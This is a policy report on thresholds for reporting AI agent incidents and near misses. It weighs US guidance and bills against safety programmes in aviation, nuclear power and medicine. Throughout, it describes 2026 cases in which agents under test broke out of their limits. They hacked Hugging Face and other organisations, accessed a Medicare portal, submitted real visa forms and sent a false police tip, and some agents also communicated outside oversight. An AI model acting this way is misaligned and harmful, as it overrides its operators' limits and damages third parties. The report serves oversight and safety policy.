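| Medicare portal | Only with attempts on other sites | Unclear | Arguable | Probably not |
| Three organisations | Yes | Yes; misconfigured tests | Yes | Arguable |
| Visa applications and police tip | Yes, if each form counts | Arguable | Probably | No |
| Epoch AI website | Yes | Probably | Probably, if the rule covers evaluators | No |

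A pattern threshold might have made the most difference at OpenAI. A monthly check on 1 July could have compared the agents' messages and internet access in late May with the alert of 27 June, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Different people dealt with the two events, and a required check would have given someone a reason to connect them. But neither event was known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so a rule with the EU's combined-effect test would have required nothing until it was too late.

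Anthropic's breaches of three organisations fit the rule best, since all three came from misconfigured tests and occurred within about four months. But if the company discovered them in a single review, counting them would not have led to a much earlier report. Even if OpenAI's agents were responsible for both the Medicare access and the attempt on the health institute, the company could not have connected the two until it found the first, possibly as late as August.

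Whether the visa applications and the police tip count as a recurring pattern depends on how the threshold defines one. All 21 forms went to government websites, so they match on action and target, but their causes may differ because the agents in the two cases may have had different instructions. The three attempts on Epoch AI's website all took place in October during one company's testing, which makes a shared cause likely. But Trajectory Labs was running the agents, so a developer counting only the events in its own logs might have counted none of them.

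## Thresholds that a single near miss can meet

One event is enough to meet a near-miss threshold, so a developer doesn't have to count events or decide which ones are similar. Defining a near miss is the hard part, because AI agents may produce an enormous number of events that could qualify. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a report on a single near miss. Voluntary US federal guidance does cover near misses, and two bills in Congress would require developers to report at least some events that harmed nobody.

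### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to a recent executive order that tells agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents. The new term doesn't mean that the guidance covers only systems more intelligent than people.

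The guidance covers control incidents and control near misses. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take, and these compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The limits include policies as well as security measures, and the operator may have imposed them only implicitly, according to the full definitions set out in National Law Review. A near miss stops short of an incident but must have "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

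Neither definition mentions harm. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss can therefore be two steps away from harm, since the agent almost escaped a limit, and escaping it might have hurt nobody.

The definitions also cover more than hacking. The guidance's examples of control incidents include an agent that operates physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes a payment. NIST's slides from May, *AI Incident Response*, had already separated incidents in which AI is attacked ("AI as the object") from those it causes ("AI as the subject").

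The word "compromise" in the definition is ambiguous. Suppose an agent tries to enter an outside company's network and a safeguard stops it. If compromising a security measure requires defeating it, the attempt is at most a near miss. But the agent has already gone beyond its task, and the limits of a task can be an implicit policy. If breaking a policy counts as compromising it, the attempt is a full incident.

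### What counts as uninstructed

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Under the guidance, an agent's actions count as instructed if it obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, or if someone has planted a backdoor in the model. These events can still be cybersecurity incidents, and other rules may require a report.

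The exclusion separates agents that obeyed an attacker, which the developer has to make harder to deceive, from agents that broke their limits unprompted, where the developer has to find out why. But the company whose network the agent entered suffers the same damage either way, and TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot for victims. In the first hours after an incident, the developer also may not know whether the agent found hidden commands. If it waits to find out before classifying the event, the report could be weeks late.

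Operator error is harder to classify. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company in these conditions may be following its operator's instructions but reaching a target the operator never intended. The guidance lists exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, which suggests that the agencies wanted to include some cases like this, but the definition of "uninstructed" suggests that such cases are excluded.

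Some critics doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in was uninstructed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to calling the models "rogue". Her post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, attributed the behaviour to faulty reward functions on a task the AI "was directed and given access to do". OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had made them less likely to refuse.

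Her explanation of the cause doesn't settle the classification, even if it's right, because OpenAI directed the agents to attack the targets in the exercise and Hugging Face wasn't one of them. But her objection does point to a loophole: the broader the operator's instructions, the fewer actions count as uninstructed. A developer that told its agents to succeed by any available means could argue that almost nothing they did was a control incident. The reference to implicit policies limits this argument, because few operators could credibly claim that they had permitted a crime.

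### Reports to two federal centres

The guidance creates no new legal duty to report. Voluntary reports would go to two federal centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised.

Organisations should also notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response. Neither SB 53 nor the two bills in Congress has a similar provision for victims.

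For near misses, the advice on evidence may matter as much as the reporting channel, because a blocked attempt leaves almost no trace without records. The guidance recommends keeping records of rejected actions and tool calls, to the extent that an investigation needs them, along with logs that an agent can't alter.

The Vanguard USA reported that the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. It therefore applies to outside evaluators such as Trajectory Labs as well as to developers. MeriTalk describes a NIST plan to update its general manual on incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunction, but NIST has set no deadlines.

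### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its four triggers are almost the same as those in California's law: unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

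The main difference is that the bill does not limit its clauses on weights and loss of control to events causing death or injury, as SB 53 does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm.

Those deletions lower the threshold a long way, perhaps further than the sponsors intended. An employee who opened a folder of model weights without permission would trigger a report, even without copying anything. "Loss of control" is a bigger problem because the bill doesn't define it. SB 53 doesn't either, but its injury requirement keeps the phrase narrow. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The FRONTIER Act might require a report for each of these events or for none of them, depending on what "loss of control" means.

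The bill would cover harmless failures, but not every near miss. It would cover unauthorised access to model weights but not a failed attempt to gain access. It also might not cover an agent that a safeguard stopped, because the agent may never have been out of control. New York's original RAISE text also covered harmless failures, but only if they demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

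A developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The bill's predecessor allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

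The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties to report frontier AI incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Federal officials would then define "loss of control" for the whole country, and experience with a similar law suggests this could be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

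### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill devoted entirely to incident reports. It would apply to models that the Secretary of Commerce designates according to their capabilities or other criteria, so a model might not have to exceed a fixed amount of training computation. Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred, and sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill divides reportable activity into seven categories.

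| Category | What a developer would report |
|---|---|
| A | Behaviour expressing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or get unauthorised access |
| B | Theft of model weights, attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out |
| C | Capabilities that could materially help large or sophisticated cyberattacks |
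| D | Evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up AI research, with possibly serious implications for security |
| E | Capabilities that could materially help someone get or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |
| F | An incident or harm of types A to E that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but that only luck or an outsider prevented |
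| G | Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation |

Categories C, D and E mostly concern what a model can do, so they are hazards in Wei and Heim's terms, not incidents. A developer could have to report a model under these categories even if nothing had gone wrong with it.

Category F is the closest thing in either bill to an explicit near-miss clause. It applies only if the developer's safeguards had nothing to do with the outcome. The bill's examples of other causes are the conduct of a third party and a user's lack of skill or intent. If an agent was about to shut down a water plant and the plant's staff happened to disconnect the computer, the developer would have to report the incident, but category F would not apply if the developer's monitoring system had stopped the agent.

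Category A probably would, however, and it makes much of category F unnecessary. It applies when a model attempts any of the listed behaviours, even if the attempt isn't serious or close to succeeding. An agent that asks for a file it has no permission to read, and is refused, may have attempted to get unauthorised access. The bill's rule for near misses where luck prevented harm is therefore narrow, while a separate paragraph very broadly covers attempts of any kind.

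The latest records show both bills still in committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed Moran's bill as introduced in late August. Their status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. A milder third House bill would set up a voluntary NIST programme for collecting reports of AI flaws and failures, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

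### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Donald Trump announced on 4 October, has made the broadest demand. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates the instruction to 10 October and reports a warning that the Force would not tolerate late notification.

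The demand is probably not legally binding, although TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster, calls it the first binding message to the industry. The broadcaster's account cites no statute or regulation, and the practices that the three agencies published six days later are voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said in a television interview on 12 October that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws may punish a company for the harm it causes, but they don't require it to report a near miss.

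The demand could still influence developers that want government contracts or fear regulation. But it gives them little to follow, because "immediately" has no stated starting point and "incidents" is undefined. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. In early November, Hoefer said this still had to be done. The process is meant to cover more kinds of events than the guidance does, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

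### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, had proposed a mandatory system in September, a month before the federal guidance. Its policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, starts from the fact that the public heard of recent incidents only through independent researchers and through disclosures by developers, victims and government testers. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so in GovAI's view the laws have gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations:

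- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports;
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

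A law that covered only released products would have missed every one of the 2026 incidents, because the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Trajectory Labs were all in training or testing at the time. Better identification of agents would have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it.

In practice, the recommendation on data has to come before the one on near misses. If a developer deletes the record of a blocked attempt, it can't report the attempt, and an authority can't check a claim that a safeguard worked. The main difference between GovAI's proposal and the federal guidance is that GovAI's would make reporting mandatory. That makes the definition of a near miss more important, because a company could face a penalty for getting it wrong.

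### How near is near?

The texts differ on how close a serious incident must come to count as a near miss. The EU code counts any situation in which one "could have" happened. The federal guidance requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk", and category F of Moran's bill requires an incident that was "reasonably likely". Imminent risks are easy enough to recognise, but foreseeable ones are much harder to limit, because a developer testing an agent's hacking skills can always foresee that it might attack the wrong target. If foreseeability alone were enough, every such test could count as a near miss before the agent did anything.

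The chemical industry accepts a very broad definition of a near miss. CCPS's *Near-misses predict future incidents* (2026), a safety bulletin for chemical plants, gives examples such as an instrument out of calibration, an outdated copy of a procedure and a pallet left on a loading dock for several days. It advises plants to report, collect and analyse all of these, though they may not need to investigate each one. This works because the reports stay inside the company, and each company has its own definition. A national authority would need one definition for all developers, and it wouldn't want reports of events as minor as the pallet left on the dock.

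A legal definition should therefore require an action, not just a condition that makes one possible. An agent's attempt to enter an outside network would count, but a wrong network setting that no agent had used would not. The developer would still have to record and fix the setting.

### Behaviour that a test provokes

Developers often test models by trying to make them misbehave. If a tester builds a scenario to find out whether a model will lie, and it does, nothing has gone wrong. Unless the threshold excludes such results, a developer that tested thoroughly would have far more to report than one that hardly tested.

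The FRONTIER Act's exclusion applies only to the deception trigger, so a loss of control during a test would still count. The exclusion in Moran's bill applies only to category A. It requires that the evaluation be the sole reason for the behaviour, that its designers meant to elicit that behaviour, and that the model not be in production use. The behaviour must also not be "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment".

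That last condition nearly cancels the exclusion, because developers usually run evaluations to learn how a model might behave once people are using it. A developer that believes its tests are realistic would have to report many of the results. A developer could avoid reporting by calling its tests unrealistic, but then it couldn't use them as evidence that the model is safe.

A simpler rule would exempt only behaviour that stayed inside the environment the developer built for it. Lies told to a simulated supervisor would be exempt. An attack on Hugging Face that began in an evaluation of hacking skills would not be, because the evaluation did not require a real victim. The rule would also cover Anthropic's three breaches without anyone having to decide whether the models' actions were "uninstructed".

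### Blocked actions and the number of reports

An agent whose request is refused may simply have made a mistake. It might request a web page that its network settings forbid, receive an error and go back to its task. An authority would learn nothing from reports of such events. But if the agent then looks for another way to reach the same page, it does so after a clear sign that the operator didn't want it there. A rule could exclude the refused request and cover only the later attempt. Van Steen et al. (2026) argue that organisations should learn from cyberattacks they have stopped as well as from those that succeeded, but a company can do that without telling the government about each one.

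The number of reports depends on how often agents misbehave and how many are running. Suppose a developer carries out 2 billion runs in six months. An official who has about 900 working hours in that time and needs half an hour to read each report could read about 1,800 reports.

| Runs with a reportable attempt | Reports in six months | Reading time | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 200 | 100 hours | 0.1 |
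| One in 1 million | 2,000 | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| One in 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 hours | 11 |
| One in 10,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 hours | 111 |

These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. They may be much higher in some tests. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 evaluation attempts, or about one for every six attempts, but this was a demanding test of hacking skills and tells us little about ordinary use. By contrast, a TechRadar article counts roughly 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October, and estimates that the true number of incidents is over 80. A state office could read 80 reports in a week. The number of reports depends almost entirely on whether the rule includes attempts that the developer's own safeguards stopped.

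The number of reports also depends on what a rule counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that counted each agent's behaviour separately would have produced about 700 reports. The federal definition avoids this because it describes an occurrence involving "one or more" agents. Moran's bill has no such wording. It would also require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders of every supplemental report within 30 days, which would be a poor use of their time if there were thousands of reports.

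### Filters

A near-miss reporting rule has to exclude most blocked requests but still cover events that came close to causing harm. It could require a report only when no more than one of the developer's safeguards was still working. This idea comes from the nuclear scale, on which an event's rating rises as fewer layers of protection remain.

Suppose agents make a million unauthorised attempts in a year, and three independent safeguards each stop 99% of the attempts that reach them. The first stops 990,000, the second stops 9,900 and the third stops 99, so one attempt gets through. If a report is due whenever an attempt reaches the last safeguard, the authority receives 100 reports rather than a million.

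The regulator would also learn from the reports whether the safeguards were independent. Suppose that an agent able to defeat the first safeguard has a 50% chance of defeating each of the others. Of the 10,000 attempts that get past the first, 5,000 reach the last safeguard and 2,500 escape. The regulator would receive 5,000 reports, half of them about escapes, so there would be one near miss for every escape instead of the 99 in the earlier case. The regulator would learn from this ratio that the last safeguard was weak.

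Under this filter, a developer with only one safeguard would have to report every blocked attempt. That burden is reasonable, since each attempt was one failure away from escape, and it gives the developer a reason to add more layers. Developers could cheat by counting flimsy measures as safeguards, so an authority would need a rule that a measure counts only if the developer has tested it and it doesn't depend on the others. As with severity ratings, the victim's defences should not count as safeguards.

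Other filters are easier to apply but miss more.

| Report a near miss only if | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one of the developer's safeguards remained | Measures how close the event came to escape | Developers may overstate their safeguards |
| Only luck or an outsider prevented harm, as in Moran's category F | Very few reports | Ignores a last safeguard that barely held |
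| The agent acted on a system outside the developer's control | Outsiders can often check it | Misses dangerous events inside the company, such as an attempt to copy model weights |
| The worst likely outcome was catastrophic | Focuses on the gravest risks | Depends on the developer's own forecast |
| The agent kept trying after a refusal | Removes most innocent mistakes | Misses an agent that succeeds at once |

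The best rule would probably require a report if an event meets either the limit of one remaining safeguard or the test of whether an agent acted on an outside system. Developers could report everything else as totals, perhaps every three months. The US Department of Energy (2025) describes a similar outlet for lesser events at its nuclear and research sites. Through a reporting category for "management concerns and issues", sites share experiences and near misses so that analysts can look for trends. Totals would not reveal much about any single event, but a sudden rise would give an authority a reason to ask for the underlying records.

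### Verdicts on the 2026 incidents

The 2026 incidents are an imperfect test of a near-miss threshold because people outside the developers found out about all of them, and no developer's own safeguard stopped the agents before they reached an outside system. This kind of threshold would add events that ended inside a developer's network, and very few of those are public. The verdicts below are this report's analysis. They assume that each text had been in force and had covered the developer's models, except where the table notes a doubt.

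| Incident | Federal guidance (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Control incident | Probably reportable as loss of control | Reportable, perhaps from the first signs in May |
| Medicare portal | Control incident | Arguable | Reportable |
| Three organisations | Arguable, as the models may have followed instructions | Arguable | Probably reportable |
| Visa applications and police tip | Control incidents, if significant | Doubtful; the model that sent the tip may also be too small | Doubtful, for the same reasons |
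| Epoch AI website | At least a near miss | Doubtful | Reportable once the developer knows |

Moran's bill would have made the greatest difference in the Hugging Face case. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. If the team had recognised this as an attempt to circumvent safeguards, a report would have been due by 7 June at the latest, almost five weeks before the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the compromise of OpenAI's internal software on 5 July might have started the 72-hour reporting period, making a report due three days before the attack. Either way, somebody at OpenAI would have had to understand what the agents were doing, and officials might still not have acted on the report in time.

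In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 15 August if the access counted as loss of control, and Moran's bill would have required one by 19 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. But under both bills the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which would then have had to decide whether to warn the Australians. Of the three texts, only the voluntary guidance advises the developer to tell the victim directly.

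Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The model was asked to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times across May and August. The case for a report under Moran's bill is weak because the form was public and the model needed no unauthorised access to use it. A developer could also dispute that the applications were "significant" under the federal guidance, since all 20 were incomplete and the department processed none of them. The same doubt applies to the false police tip, although the guidance lists contacting outsiders without permission as an example.

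The attempts on Epoch AI's website fit a near-miss threshold best. The agents tried exploits but reached no private data, and Moran's bill would cover the attempts regardless of how close they came to succeeding. As under SB 53, the reporting period would begin only when the model's developer learned of the attempts. The federal guidance also applies to evaluators, so Trajectory Labs could have reported the attempts itself.

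## What near-miss reports teach that harm reports do not

An agent may still pose some risk after a developer has run it 10,000 times without harming anyone. If each run has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that all 10,000 are harmless is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the risk per run is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The true risk could be anywhere below that, and harm reports can't narrow the range when no harm has occurred.

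Now suppose the logs show that in 20 of those runs the agent got as far as the last safeguard, which stopped it every time. The estimated risk of harm per run is:

risk = (20 ÷ 10,000) × q

Here q is the share of such events that would get past the last safeguard. If q is one in 100, the risk is 2 in 100,000. If q is one in five, the same 20 reports imply a risk of 4 in 10,000, which is 20 times as high.

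| Share that gets past the last safeguard (q) | Estimated risk per run | Chance that the safeguard stops all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 5 | 4 in 10,000 | 1% |

The last column treats the near misses as a test of the safeguard. A safeguard that failed one time in five would almost certainly have let something through by now, so the highest estimate is hard to believe. But with only 20 successes, q could still be as high as 14% by the same 95% standard. That would put the risk at 2.8 in 10,000, almost exactly the upper bound from the harm record alone.

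The developer learns from the near misses how often its agents reach the last safeguard and which safeguard to test, though the near misses alone don't lower the worst-case estimate of risk. If staff then staged 1,000 similar attempts and the safeguard stopped every one, the upper bound on q would fall to about 0.3%, and the risk at the observed rate of near misses would be at most about 6 in a million. The developer would have had no reason to run that test if it had looked only at harm.

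Near misses can also reveal a change sooner. If one attempt in 100 gets past the last safeguard and causes harm, and a software update doubles the number of attempts, the expected number of harm events in 10,000 runs rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Probably nobody would notice, because the chance of seeing no harm would fall only from 82% to 67%. Near misses would rise from about 20 to about 40, which is hard to overlook. This works only if the share of attempts that cause harm stays the same. An update that made agents better at defeating the last safeguard could raise the risk while the count of near misses fell, because some attempts that would have been near misses would succeed.

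Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected near-miss reports for decades, and each has had to handle the unknown q differently.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit a mountain while approaching Washington. The pilots told their company, which had no way of passing the information to other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain on the same approach and killed all 92 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

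NASA receives the reports because the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all file reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Most analysts are former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name and address, delete the identifying details from their own record, and destroy the original. If several people report the same event, the analysts merge the reports into one record.

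The returned strip matters because it proves that the reporter filed, and filing brings limited protection. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
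- the pilot filed within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The second condition makes ASRS a near-miss system in practice, because a pilot who has had an accident gains no protection by reporting it to NASA.

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, and NASA now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. From 1976 to 2023 the staff issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports, but in the last ten years of that period the ratio was closer to one in 600. The additional reports may describe lesser hazards, or the analysts may have less time for each one, and the published totals are consistent with either explanation.

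The alerts can lead to quick, cheap repairs. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake the area for a taxiway in bad weather. The FAA learned from another alert, without a crash, that its charts for pilots and controllers showed a holding pattern, the loop that waiting aircraft fly, turning in different directions. It arranged a correction. A third alert led Charlotte airport to work with ramp controllers after one of them had given a crew the wrong taxi instructions. NASA chose these examples, and they record what officials promised, not how many accidents were avoided.

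The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. By 2023 the total had recovered, and NASA called the surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but a surge could also mean more danger, and the total alone can't show which. ASRS routinely cautions users of its data that reports are voluntary, so a count gives only the minimum number of such events. An unsigned reference page, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, says people often treat the database as statistically valid anyway.

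This limits the use of ASRS in the arithmetic above. It is useful for finding particular hazards, but it doesn't provide the number of flights on which a type of near miss occurred or the value of q.

### How the nuclear regulator calculates the missing number

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates q directly. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculates how likely an event at a nuclear plant was to end in damage to the reactor core. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

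The law requires nuclear plant operators to report certain events to the NRC. A contractor screens out about 85% of these reports. For the rest, an analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened, marking the equipment that failed as failed and leaving everything else at its usual probability of failing. The model then gives a new probability of core damage.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the power grid, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other works, but the analyst asks what would have happened if it hadn't. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and the crew would then fail to restore power in time one time in 100, the probability of core damage was 1 in 5,000.

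NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets these cut-offs:

| Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The storm in the example would be an important precursor. When equipment is broken but nothing else goes wrong, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. For events that upset the reactor itself, such as an emergency shutdown, the cut-off for counting as a precursor can be higher than one in a million, depending on the plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the fire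 did not count as a precursor.

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports, analysed 24 events and found nine precursors among them, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). It identified a tenth, a failed generator at Waterford, through an inspection, because the operator had filed no event report. The programme found 74 precursors over the ten years to 2024. No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered core damage since 1979, so a rule that required reports only after core damage would have produced none in that decade.

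The 74 precursors provide information that an unbroken record of safe operation could not. Emergency generators were among the equipment that failed most often, and they were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The NRC found no statistically significant trend over the full decade, so the cluster may be chance, but it still gives inspectors a reason to check the generators.

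The events also differed greatly in risk. Two important precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. A regulator that only counted precursors would give those two the same weight as the others.

Some of the most dangerous events in the programme's history harmed nobody outside the plant. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 40%. The most recent significant precursor, at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, combined several faults discovered on different dates, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel.

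Davis-Besse also appears on the list for 24 September 1977, when a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The regulator and the reactor's manufacturer had known about the earlier event, but no clear warning had reached the Three Mile Island operators. The NRC rated the 1977 event, at 1 in 1,000, only after the accident. A near-miss report is therefore of little use unless someone works out what it means for other plants and tells them.

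### Faults that overlap

The NRC pays special attention to faults that overlap in time, which it calls windowed events. In one of its examples, a generator fails a monthly test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked at any time since the last successful test. During that month, the plant's other generator was out of service for five days of planned maintenance, so the plant had no working generator for those five days and nobody there knew it.

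Analysts look for such overlaps by searching up to a year of other reports from the same plant. They miss some because operators usually don't have to tell the NRC that one component has failed if a second can do the same job. Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to inspectors.

OpenAI missed a similar overlap before the Hugging Face attack because different teams dealt with the warning signs of late May and 5 July. A reporting threshold applied to one event at a time can miss such overlaps, as the nuclear rules sometimes do. This is another reason to keep the threshold for recording events well below the one for reporting them.

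### Hospitals and the reports nobody files

ASRS and the precursor programme both rely on people recognising an event and reporting it, which hospital staff often fail to do. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared the harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records with the hospitals' own incident reports, which had captured only about 14% of the harm events. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting.

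Those were events that harmed patients. Near misses leave less trace in medical records, so staff probably report an even smaller share of them, though that share is also harder to measure.

The share reported can be much higher when an event is conspicuous. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike is sudden and often leaves marks that a mechanic will find, while a wrong dose that does no obvious damage may leave nothing to find. Taking reports from several sources can help identify more incidents. In an emergency department study that Wei and Heim also describe, healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, relatives and the hospital's risk managers added others.

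Under-reporting and overload can occur together. By the late 2010s, England's national system for patient safety incidents was receiving about two million reports a year, most of them about events that had harmed nobody. Reading every report for half an hour would take more than 550 full-time staff. In practice, national reviewers usually read individual reports only if they involved death or severe harm. Most of the others, including near misses, went into a database that analysts could search by topic.

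The health service received two million reports but could not tell from them how many errors occurred, because hospitals differed in what they reported. The reports also did not guarantee that somebody was working on each problem. A law that made developers report every blocked action could have the same limitations.

### Heinrich's triangle

Much of the enthusiasm for near-miss reporting goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. They infer that preventing enough of the small accidents at the bottom will prevent the large one.

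The ratio itself has little support. Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele have pointed out that Heinrich's underlying records are not available, so nobody can check how he arrived at it. No single ratio is likely to fit every industry, because the share of near misses that would have become disasters (q in the earlier arithmetic) varies from one kind of event to another.

The more important dispute is about whether minor accidents and disasters have the same causes, so that reducing the first also reduces the second. If they don't, a company can work hard on the wrong problem. The usual example is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were operating safely. But falls and cuts have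 little to do with the pressure in a distillation tower, so reducing them did not make an explosion less likely.

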